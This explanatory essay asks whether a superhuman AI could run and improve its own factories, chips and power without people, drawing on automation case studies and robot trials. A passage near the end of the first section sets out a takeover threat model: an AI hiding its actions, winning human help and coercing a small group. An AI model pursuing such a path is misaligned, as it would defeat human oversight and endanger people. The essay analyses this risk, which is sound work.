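# Could a superhuman AI run and improve its own factories, chips and power supply without people?

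## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system in use today depends on people. Miners dig up the raw materials for its chips, engineers keep the chip plants running, builders put up the data centres that house the chips, and power workers supply the electricity. Some forecasters think a superhuman AI could end this dependence. Such a system would do better than the best people at practically all cognitive work, including engineering and management, and they argue that it could run, repair, expand and improve all of this infrastructure without people.

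"Production infrastructure" here means everything that goes into making and powering an AI and its machines: mines, materials plants, chip plants, power stations, data centres, robots and transport. A plant's operation is "unattended" only if nobody is on site and nobody supervises or repairs it remotely. "Lights-out" factories, so called because machines can work in the dark, usually don't meet this definition, because people still help remotely and the floor is empty only for a time.

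Whether such a system could run unattended is mostly an engineering question, separate from whether owners, regulators and governments would let it.

### Four abilities

"Running its own factories" could mean four different things. An AI might operate existing plants. It might also repair them, which is harder because faults are unpredictable and repairs often need spare parts that somebody has to make. It might build more plants, which means putting up buildings and filling them with machines from other factories. Or it might invent better ones, for which no instructions exist yet.

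A NASA study team made much the same division in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a study of a factory on the Moon that would build further factories out of lunar soil. The team distinguished five kinds of behaviour:

- production, in which a machine turns inputs into useful output and itself stays as it was;
- repair, which leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged;
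- replication, the manufacture of a complete copy;
- growth, in which the machine adds to its own mass but keeps its design;
- evolution, in which its structure or function becomes more complex.

Replication and growth are both ways of getting more capacity, so the five come down to the four above.

The NASA team also saw that it can be trivial or enormously hard for a machine to copy itself, depending on what it starts with. In an easy case, a row of identical industrial robots might each be complete except for one fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. The robot has in a sense reproduced, but only because somebody else made everything except the last connection. The hardest case would be a machine that could copy itself from a cloud of loose atoms. The team suggested measuring the difficulty by the length of the shortest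 program that can do the job. They estimated no more than about a trillion bits for a lunar factory that starts from raw soil, compared with ten billion for the human genome and a hundred trillion for the contents of a human brain.

The same scale applies to factories on Earth. Engineers use the word closure for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. A plant that assembles robots from purchased motors, batteries and chips has very little closure, however few people work there, so it is close to the robot with its fuse on this scale.

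### The argument in premises

The case for the claim goes roughly as follows.

1. Some factories already run with very few people.
2. An AI that can do all cognitive work can also direct machines in the physical work that people still do.
3. Machines under such direction can make everything the system needs, including more machines, chips and power plants.
4. The AI can improve both itself and its machines.
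5. Nobody intervenes to stop it.
6. Therefore, a superhuman AI would come to run, repair, enlarge and improve its own production infrastructure without people.

The claim that some factories run with few people is an observation, based on the record of lights-out plants and the list of jobs people still do in and around them. A factory that runs through the night and has a maintenance crew in the morning shows that machines can operate a plant, but gives no evidence that they can repair one.

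*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the clearest recent argument that an AI able to do people's thinking could also do their physical work. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job must already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job, and would lack only actuators, the motors and grippers that move things. People have used remote manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. In each case a person directed a machine that did the physical work, so an AI that can do that person's thinking should be able to take over.

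This seems right for tasks that somebody has already done by remote control. It is weaker for tasks that nobody has done that way, and it leaves open how long the machine lasts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, debated this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee holds that robot hands are much less capable than human ones, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week can't replace a body that can work for decades. Cotra leans towards thinking that poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do. The relevant evidence is how well robots do varied, unplanned work. Trials in which an AI manages an enterprise for months also matter, because directing a factory is a very long task.

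Binder is confident that an autonomous industrial sector could make its own inputs, with no human labour and nothing from the rest of the economy, and that the Earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. The evidence against this comes from supply chains, above all for chips, and from the tacit knowledge of the people who work in them, which they use every day but have never written down.

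The premise about improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine intellectually superior to people could design even better machines. Measurements of what AI now contributes to AI research and hardware design are relevant to this premise. But doubting it is not in itself a reason to doubt that machines could run, repair and build more of today's plants. Binder assumes no new technology and no recursive self-improvement (a loop in which an AI improves the things that make AI better, and the improved AI does so again), and still concludes that a machine economy would multiply quickly by copying what exists.

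The premise that nobody intervenes differs from the others because it could be false even if every machine worked perfectly. Binder argues that a ban in one place would only move construction elsewhere, and that eventually "someone would say yes". The relevant evidence is what owners, lawmakers and militaries do when they can remove people from the work. They may remove the workers but keep an off switch. In the NASA team's design for a lunar factory, nobody worked inside, but people could override the control system from outside at any time.

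The premises about machines and inputs can also fail by a small margin. If machines can do 99 per cent of the work and people must do the rest, the system still needs some people, and a useful test of the claim has to cover that case.

### If everyone dropped dead

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) proposes a test for whether a population of AI systems is self-sufficient. The population passes if it has enough physical infrastructure that the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Cotra wanted to replace the term AGI, which people define so loosely that they can disagree about whether it already exists. Her test leaves less room for disagreement because anyone can picture the outcome it describes.

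Cotra's post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes what the surviving machines would have to do. To keep running, they would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, buildings and chips. To multiply, they could at first run more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power sources. To keep multiplying for a long time, they would have to find new materials and energy sources as old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks meeting these long-term demands would require new science. The word "indefinitely" therefore implies an ability to invent, since a system that could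 only copy today's plants would eventually fail.

Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as ability. Coinlive reported that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defines AGI as an AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and somebody had loaded it into robot bodies. Buterin granted that this would be very hard to measure. Cotra's test, unlike his definition, doesn't assume that the AI is given robot bodies. Suppose an AI could run the power grid through robots, but people still built and maintained the power plants. If everyone died, the AI might be unable to make enough robots before the grid failed. It would meet Buterin's definition but would probably fail Cotra's test, though she allows that it might find a clever solution.

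Cotra counts this as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers to automate as soon as AIs can do the work, because automated production would be faster and cheaper, so the gap between ability and deployment should be short. Lee's example of pavement delivery robots is a reason to doubt that. They looked ready to spread everywhere when he first wrote about them, but six years later they had not. If he is right about how slowly working machines spread, a population of AIs could fail the test for a long time only because nobody had built the robots.

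### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Nobody can run this test, and it can only have a yes-or-no result. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra set out three thresholds that apply to one sector of the economy at a time. To state them, let *Y* be a sector's output with both people and machines, *M* its output with the machines alone, and *H* its output with the people alone.

- **Adequacy:** *M* > 0. The machines by themselves produce something, however little.
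- **Parity:** *M* > *H*. Losing the machines would now hurt more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** *M* > *Y*. Output goes up when the people leave.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand still and output would fall by 100 per cent, just as it would have done a thousand years ago. Cotra supposes that yields would also fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers had to give up their machinery. With *Y* set at 100, *H* is therefore below 10 and *M* is zero. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines each make the other more productive. For the same reason, no figure for how much machines contribute can show how close a sector is to running without people.

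AI has reached supremacy in chess. Someone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would do best to use only computers. A person teamed with a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the machine on every move, so the person adds expense without improving the play.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two domains, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She thinks these domains will determine how fast the others advance. AI research is the work of finding better methods and models. AI production is everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, chip plants, equipment makers and power plants.

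| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs make some progress with no human researchers | Machines turn out some chips and power with no human workers |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people | Losing the AIs would cut output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up when the people leave | Output rises when the people leave |

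She expects research to be automated before production. AIs improved by automated research would learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, from far less data. Automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough actuators for it to operate.

Self-sufficiency belongs in the production column. Cotra places supremacy in production well past the point at which AI is barely self-sufficient. Bare self-sufficiency is closer to adequacy but requires somewhat more. If a tenth of the chips fail every year and the machines alone can replace only a twentieth, production is adequate but the AI population still shrinks. The dropped-dead test is also broader than adequacy because it removes people from every sector at once, including all those that supply the chip plants, rather than from just one.

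### Counting the people it could not do without

It is also hard to tell when adequacy has been reached. Cotra remarks that nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs when they could only just manage it, and the owner of a chip plant has even less reason to send the staff home to see whether the plant keeps running. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, people still do a few tasks here and there, and no one is sure how replaceable those people are. During that period, an estimate of how many people the system could not do without would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

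In 2010 the writer Charles Stross asked a version of this question without AI, namely how few people could maintain the present level of technological civilisation. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his range of 100 million to one billion. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America and the European Union, plus Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. He based the lower figure on the need for specialists, in a passage that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces. Civil aviation alone might take half a million people, and a specialty that employs only 500 must train about 20 a year to replace those who leave, so it also needs teachers. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* estimates about 600 million, assuming 400 million people in the United States, 100 million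 abroad who produce for them, and another 100 million who supply those producers. These are all rough guesses, and they include the work of providing what people want as well as what machines need.

Cotra proposes a narrower count in her debate with Lee. She asks how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs, and guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole production stack, recording what people and robots do at each step, and then track the number of people needed as it shrinks.

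Such a count would have to record the workers' skills and locations as well as their number. Cotra imagines an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. That is a much weaker form of dependence than needing a thousand chip engineers. Lee thinks the earpiece arrangement could work in principle but would take tens of millions of workers, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the one per cent of the work that its robots cannot do, that person has to be in Chile. The count also needs a boundary, but Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. The indispensable workers also have to eat, so farmers belong in the count unless machines grow the food.

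How low the number has to go depends on the forecast. For economic growth, it need not reach zero. Binder argues that physical production has always been limited by the supply of workers, who can't be manufactured, so extra factories are of little use without staff. Once robots can do most of the work, output can go back into building more capacity and growth compounds, while people whose jobs machines have taken can move to the tasks that remain. He also argues that political accountability has been supported by governments' need for citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A state with an automated industrial base could do without most of them, and could also field more firepower than a far more populous rival.

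Whether an AI could do without the last few people matters mainly for the risk of human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes his team's search for ways an AI could wipe out humanity. They concluded that it would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on some of them would stop working too. Taking power requires less, since an AI could in principle keep control while people went on doing essential physical jobs for it. This is why Cotra cares whether an AI would still need a million people, a hundred thousand or a thousand. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, it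 might get all the help it required from a small group, whether coerced or willing.

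## Factories that run without workers today, and what people still do for them

The factory most often cited as running without workers belongs to FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers. FANUC began making robots with robots in January 1981. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, nobody attended the plant during one or two of its three shifts. Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, cites a CNN Money report that by 2003 a FANUC plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month, building about 50 robots a day. Assembly Magazine puts the limit at 600 hours, or 25 days, but adds that people are there for routine maintenance and in case something goes wrong, though they don't assemble anything or move parts. So the 600 hours may be time without operators but with other staff still in the building.

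Visitors' accounts fit that reading. Anderson's *More Robots = More Jobs* (2014) describes a tour past rows of untended machines, during which the whole group turned to stare at a single worker, who seemed to be cleaning or lubricating something. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, said that only a handful of people work at some of the company's factories and that robots assemble robots at one site. Most of the company's factory staff are engineers, whose phones alert them to faults. On its website, though, FANUC claims long unmanned running only for machining, the cutting of metal parts, and describes workers and robots assembling heavy parts together at another of its factories.

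Philips makes electric shavers at a plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, that has 128 robots and nine human quality inspectors, according to Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023). John Markoff visited the plant for the New York Times, and his article *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012) gives the same number of robot arms but "several dozen workers per shift", about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China where people assemble shavers by hand. The nine may be only the inspectors at the end of the line, or the staff may have shrunk since his visit. At the time, people worked all three daily shifts throughout the year, so the plant was never unattended.

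Xiaomi's plant in the Changping district of Beijing can make about 10 million phones a year. Its founder, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated", and some outlets took this to mean that nobody works there. Lam, for example, writes that the plant operates without any human presence. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) more cautiously reported that robots do most of the work. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* gives the company's figure for automation across the whole production line as 81 per cent, with people still supervising and maintaining the machines. Both percentages can be right, because Xiaomi decides which processes are key. However, the company's claim that the plant makes a phone every second can't be right, because that would come to more than 31 million phones a year, about three times the plant's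 capacity.

### Robots that build robots

Two Chinese companies opened production lines for humanoid robots in September 2026. UBTech started its plant at Liuzhou on 12 September and claims that it fully realises a model of robots building robots, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes a more modest arrangement, in which UBTech's own robots play a supporting role, unstacking, loading and carrying materials alongside human operators. Final assembly relies on robotic arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators, which are lifting aids that a person normally guides.

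UBTech's figures also suggest that its factory runs only during human working hours. At one robot every ten minutes, the planned 10,000 a year would take about 1,700 hours, or one eight-hour shift on about 210 days. Running day and night, the same line would make more than 50,000. The limited hours could reflect a need for staff, but they could also reflect weak demand, since UBTech sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

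The carmaker XPENG launched its humanoid robot production line in Guangzhou on 8 September. The company told Xinhua that machines carry out more than 80 per cent of the core manufacturing processes, and a finished robot walked off the line at the launch (*XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*, 2026). Mass production is due to start in January 2027, and at full capacity the line is expected to produce one robot every two and a half minutes (Faisal, *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor*, 2026). The first robots will mostly greet customers, guide visitors and carry small items, and XPENG has not assigned them to build more robots.

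Nearly all of this information comes from the companies. An outsider's visit to a third Chinese robot maker, Unitree, gives some idea of how much to discount it. In *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, Chen (2026) reports seeing one or two automated lines in the building where the robots' motors are made, with people working at old-fashioned winding machines on the rest of the floor. Unitree had released a video of a humanoid doing assembly there and called it "an actual deployment". In its prospectus for investors, the company called the same work a pilot and described assembly as "currently mainly manual".

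Chen thinks Unitree is right to build by hand. Labour made up only 8 per cent of its production costs in 2025, when it made almost 32,000 robots. Unitree expects a new motor line to cut the labour in each motor by more than half, but the cost of one robot model by less than 2 per cent. A factory may therefore employ many people only because their labour is cheap, so their presence is weak evidence about what machines could do.

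### The work that is left

Automation has gone furthest in loading and unloading. In 2002, The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* described a plastics plant in Connecticut where 14 moulding machines made gears all night and dropped them into boxes, which workers collected in the morning. At FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, robots find each part with a camera, grip it and place it in the cutting machine. People still often start the process. Manufacturing Dive reports that operators at one American manufacturer start the machines in the last hour or two of a shift, then leave them to run overnight.

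An automated factory can switch quickly between product versions that engineers have prepared for. FANUC has automated changing the jaws that hold parts in its lathes, and the supplier of the Philips robots told Assembly Magazine that the line needs only a few minutes of teaching to accept new parts. Switching to a product that nobody has planned for is much harder. Engineers may need to create new grippers, fixtures and programs, then run weeks of trials.

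Factories have reduced repair work mainly by preventing faults. At its sheet-metal plant, FANUC installed devices that clean the dies (the shaped tools that bend the metal) and made some equipment wireless because cables kept causing trouble. When something wears out or breaks, a person usually replaces it. Quality checking is more automated than repair, and machines can check a weld or the angle of a bend against a standard. A person still has to set the standard and decide whether an unfamiliar blemish matters. An AI with good vision and engineering knowledge could probably make that decision without any new hardware.

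Unforeseen faults are harder to hand over to machines. An engineering professor told The Wall Street Journal about a small machine shop that had run well at night until it took an order for parts in a costly alloy. A die broke when nobody was there, and the machine could not raise an alarm. In the morning the staff found parts all over the floor, and the loss wiped out the shop's profit for the quarter. The gas producer Air Products had its unstaffed plants alert an operator at home when a motor overheated or a valve stuck. The operator tried to restart the process by computer and, if that failed, drove to the site. An AI could do the remote part of that job, but not the site visit.

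All these plants also depend on work done elsewhere. Materials and parts made up about 82 per cent of Unitree's production costs, and each part came from a factory with its own operators, repairers and suppliers. Even a robot factory with no workers could therefore depend on thousands of people in its supply chain.

### Why unattended plants make the same thing over and over

Siemens' *Lights-out factory* describes unattended running as easy for a standard product mass-produced on a fixed schedule, and harder when products are complex or come in many variants. Part of the reason is cost, since automating a step means designing a gripper, a fixture to hold the part, a feeder to present it the right way up, and a program. If that costs a million dollars, it adds 10 cents to each of 10 million phones but 100 dollars to each of 10,000 robots. A person can learn the same step in an afternoon and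 a different one the next day.

The other part is reliability. Engineers make a production line reliable by fixing the cause of each failure as it occurs, so a line that has made the same thing for years has had most of its common faults removed. Switching to a new part introduces new ways for the line to jam. The machine shop with the broken die, for example, ran without trouble until it changed its material.

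Plants that make a variety of products often divide the work between people and robots. At DS3, a Japanese machining plant, operators make the small batches by day and robots make the medium-sized ones at night. The robots can work unattended for up to 72 hours (Seisanzai Japan, 2019). A FANUC manager told Assembly Magazine that manufacturing is moving towards short product lives and more variation, and that he hears less about lights-out factories than he used to.

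### How often a line stops

A long production line can halt often even if each machine in it is very reliable. Suppose a line has *N* stations, each of which stops at random once every *T* hours on average, and any stop halts the whole line. The average time between halts is then *T*/*N*. With 500 stations that each stop once every 2,000 hours, the line halts every 4 hours on average. For the line to halt only once a day, each station would have to run for an average of 12,000 hours between stops. To match FANUC's 600 hours, each would have to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years.

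In the 1920s the A. O. Smith company built a plant in Milwaukee that finished a car frame every eight seconds. Each frame went through more than 500 operations. Assembly Magazine calls the plant the world's first fully automated one, but it still needed 180 operators.

Even a line that halts once a day on average may stop during the night. If stops come at random, its chance of running for eight hours without one is e^(−8/24), or about 72 per cent. For the line that halts every 4 hours on average, the chance is 14 per cent.

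Letting the line recover from most of its stops is a more practical way to reach 600 hours than building stations that last 34 years, which nobody does. At Tsukuba, if a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again. If a line could clear 95 per cent of its stops this way, the 500 stations would need outside help every 80 hours instead of every 4.

Self-diagnosis mostly shortens each halt. A line that runs for four hours and then stops for an hour while someone looks for the fault is working 80 per cent of the time. If the line can locate the fault itself and the fix takes ten minutes, that rises to 96 per cent. Self-diagnosis makes halts less frequent only when it detects wear early enough for someone to replace the part at a planned time.

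Spare capacity can help much more, provided that something repairs the machines that fail. If each station has two machines and either can do the work alone, the line halts only when the second fails before the first is repaired. If each machine fails about once in 2,000 hours and a repair takes 8 hours, any one pair goes down at a rate of 2/2,000 × 8/2,000 per hour, or once in 250,000 hours. A line of 500 pairs therefore halts about once in 500 hours, even though the machines themselves are no more reliable. Without repairs, failed machines accumulate, and the same line will typically stop after about three days. Buffers, which are stocks of half-finished parts between stations, also depend on quick repair, because they keep the rest of the line busy during a stop only until they run out.

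Repair robots would fill that gap. If the line cleared 95 per cent of its stops itself and robots fixed 90 per cent of the rest, it would need a person once every 800 hours, or about once a month. These percentages are illustrative, and the robots would add to the upkeep, since they also break down and use spare parts. The faults that still reached a person would be the strangest ones, which no retry or repair routine covered. General intelligence should help most with these, because the hard part is often working out what happened.

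For a factory owner, one visit a month would be a triumph. But the plant would still fail Cotra's dropped-dead test, probably within weeks.

Such gains have come slowly at FANUC's sheet-metal plant. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the first building opened in 2000 with cutting, bending, welding and painting all automated, but it had too many minor stoppages. FANUC added buffers and robot vision in a second building in 2011, and more inspection in a third in 2016. When it renewed the first building in 2022, its stated goal was to run for long hours with "minimal staff".

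### Factories that went back to people

General Motors began making axles in 1986 at Vanguard, a test plant in Saginaw, Michigan, with more than 50 robots. It planned to employ 42 hourly workers over two shifts and run a third shift with nobody there. In tests the plant could switch from one axle design to another in under ten minutes, but it never reached its goal of running without workers, and GM closed it in 1992. According to Tom Hedberg, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology quoted in Assembly Magazine, many projects of that period failed because computers were weak, many robots were unreliable, and engineers could not simulate a plant before building it. Managers also explained their aims badly, so workers distrusted the machines.

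Two computer makers built highly automated factories that adapted poorly to changes in their products. IBM built a plant in Texas to assemble keyboards without people, but its fixed tooling couldn't handle variation in the product. In 1984, Apple opened a Macintosh factory where machines did more than 90 per cent of the assembly. Jim Smith, a consultant who had argued with Steve Jobs about the plan, recalls that the components soon became much smaller and the plant couldn't adjust. It closed in 1992.

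Tesla repeated the experiment with its Model 3 car. In 2018, after replacing robots with people at the factory in Fremont, California, Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans are underrated. In public remarks that spring, he said Tesla had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts that didn't work, and that its robots had struggled to pick up the fluffy fibreglass mats that went on top of the battery packs. Tests then showed that the cars didn't need the mats.

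A more intelligent controller would probably have avoided some of these failures. An AI better than the best engineers should notice that a part is useless before designing a robot to install it, and see in simulation that a conveyor system will jam. Smith also thought Jobs had misjudged the finances by expecting the equipment to pay for itself too quickly. Worker distrust would matter less in a plant that had hardly any workers.

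Intelligence would help less with the hardware. Good management can get a worn gripper replaced in time, but it can't make the worn one precise. It also couldn't have saved IBM's keyboard plant immediately, because even if an AI designed new tooling in an hour, something would still have to cut the steel, install the tooling and run trials until it worked. How much of that work robots could do depends on their hands and durability as well as their control.

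Removing the last few workers from a factory is expensive. Steve Ward of IBM told The Wall Street Journal that his company had once imagined assembling printers with nobody present, but found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". It did better to spend the money on designs that were easier to assemble. Enno de Boer of the consultancy McKinsey told Assembly Magazine that removing the last 30 per cent of operators is inherently expensive. Much of that expense is engineers' time, which a superhuman AI would make cheap. Companies that stop at 80 or 90 per cent automation do so mostly because of what engineers cost compared with assembly workers, so their decisions are weak evidence about whether the rest is possible.

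An AI that produced only for itself could also avoid much of the variety that IBM and Apple could not handle. With no customers to please, it could make one model of robot and one of motor, unchanged for years. But the AI is also supposed to improve its machines, and every improvement means a changeover. The faster its designs improved, the less its factories could benefit from the long, repetitive runs that have so far made unattended operation possible.

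## Robots for the work that fixed machines cannot do

A fixed machine can be fast and precise because familiar parts come to it one at a time, always in the same position. But to repair a pump that has seized up behind a pipe, a robot or person has to go to it, see what is wrong, reach in and cope with a rusted bolt that isn't on any drawing. Builders change their own workplace every day, and miners have to follow the ore. Lee gives climbing poles and squeezing through crawl spaces to lay cable as examples of work that still needs people.

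Machines already do much of the moving around. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes thousands of driverless trucks working in mines with little human oversight. Handling objects is harder because it requires more precision. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but the same error would make it miss or knock over a glass it was reaching for. Construction requires both skills on a site that keeps changing, and construction robots mostly do single steps such as bricklaying or surveying.

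### From camera images to movements

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, whereas a learned controller works out each movement from camera images. Many learned controllers are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that developers train first on large collections of images and text, then on recordings of robots at work. The network receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cover in the rack". It outputs numbers that specify the next short movement of each joint. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. If the cover slips, the next image shows its new position and the network adjusts the next movement.

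The controller is a function *a* = π(*o*, *l*), where *o* is the sensor readings, *l* is the instruction and *a* is the movement. Developers mostly fit this function to demonstrations. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method, in which a person steers the robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times and the network learns to mimic the recordings. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and the training favours whatever led to success.

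A robot trained only by imitation may fail when it meets an object or a room that was not in the recordings. Rivière and Denain consider this the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot doing the task it was tuned for in the place where it was tuned. Broader training data seems to help. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a test by the robot maker Figure in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots completed 56 per cent of the household tasks, against 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Even so, a repair robot that failed almost half the time in unfamiliar places would need a lot of supervision.

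### Results from plants in 2026

The best-documented factory trial is at Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, where humanoids load self-tapping nuts at one station. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), their success rate rose from 90.2 to 98 per cent in four months, one percentage point below the rate for human workers. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, adds that the robots keep to 76-second cycles but people still have to step in. Other Chinese companies gave their results to Xinhua for *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The table lists these results alongside the strongest ones in Epoch AI's survey. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

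| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed against a person | Length of run and human help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi humanoid, loading nuts | 98% | Keeps to a 76-second cycle | Some help, amount not given | TechNode; Parolari |
| G2 robot, work at an electronics maker | No errors in 2,283 tasks | Not given | 8 hours | Xinhua |
| G2 robot, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Not given | Up to 1.4 times as fast | Not given | Xinhua |
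| Aitu robot, separating pieces of fabric | 97%, for one type of fabric | Not given | Not given | Xinhua |
| CATL humanoid, plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | About equal | Not given | Rivière and Denain |
| Figure humanoid, handling parcels | 95% | About a quarter | 1 hour | Rivière and Denain |
| DYNA robot, folding napkins | 99.4% | 60% | 24 hours, no help | Rivière and Denain |

A robot that makes one attempt every 76 seconds will make about 379 in an eight-hour shift. Even with a 98 per cent success rate, about eight of those will fail. At 90 per cent, Xiaomi's figure in July for sorting the side covers of centre consoles, about 38 would fail. Failures matter less if the robot can notice them and try again. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026), Xiaomi announced in November that its robots had sorted these covers for a full eight-hour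 shift, meeting the day's production needs and correcting their own errors. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many parts the robots sorted or how many attempts failed.

The G2's clean run is more informative because we know it covered 2,283 tasks. If the robot's true error rate were 1 in 760, it would still complete that many without a mistake about one time in 20. At the pace of the trial, 760 tasks take two hours and forty minutes. The result therefore can't rule out an error every three hours or so, whereas FANUC's untended machines are said to run for 600 hours. DYNA's reported speed also needs checking. The robot folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 100 seconds. If that is 60 per cent of human speed, the person in the comparison took a minute to fold each napkin, which seems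 slow.

The most useful figure for judging unattended operation would be how many hours a robot works between human interventions, but companies rarely publish it. They publish even less about help from remote operators. Loki Robotics is more open than most. Its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, and the company says they needed a remote operator in many unusual situations.

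All the tasks in the table are also repetitive and done at a single station. The task closest to repair in Epoch AI's survey is plugging in cables inside a computer case, where space is tight and the view is poor. As of February, no robot had attempted the whole job, and none could assemble IKEA furniture. In the closest attempt at the furniture, a robot positioned the planks while a person did all the screwing.

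### Is it the control or the body?

Cotra and Binder think that better control would remove most of these limits. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion. His evidence includes remotely operated arms and the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People farm and weld with the hook even though it has no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better than it is.

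The example shows that much manual work doesn't need delicate fingers. But it makes the case for robots look a little stronger than it is, because most people who wear a hook also have a natural hand, and they can feel the pull of the cable in their shoulder.

Brooks has been building humanoids since 1992 and now sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he has experience and a commercial interest. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch. In an experiment at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and no robot hand has nearly as many. Brooks adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

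But the woman did light the match. Losing the feeling in her fingertips made her slower than usual by about as much as robots are slower than people now, which Rivière and Denain put at three to ten times. For an AI with plenty of robots and no customers waiting, a fourfold loss of speed would delay the work but not prevent it. Brooks can fairly reply that she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and could sense the forces in her muscles, which many robots can't.

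Brooks also argues that robots lack the data they need to learn touch. Neural networks mastered speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them. No such technology exists for touch, he argues, so companies that train robots on videos of people's hands are leaving out the forces that matter. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. According to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), Xiaomi's nut-loading robot combines vision with touch sensing, which suggests that Brooks is right about the value of touch but too pessimistic about how soon companies would start using it.

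One way to tell whether a robot's body or its control is the problem is to have a skilled person operate it remotely. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough and only the control is missing. A failure would be harder to interpret. Holson notes that today's operators get no force feedback from the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them, so a perfect controller connected directly to the sensors might succeed where a person fails. Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle has been a lack of demand rather than a lack of knowledge.

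### Robots that worked and did not spread

Lee also objects that robots wear out too soon, which would be a problem even if they had perfect hands. A prototype may run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He thinks a similar problem slowed the spread of Starship's pavement delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour and needed no major breakthrough. He isn't sure what held them back, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch did not earn enough to pay for this work.

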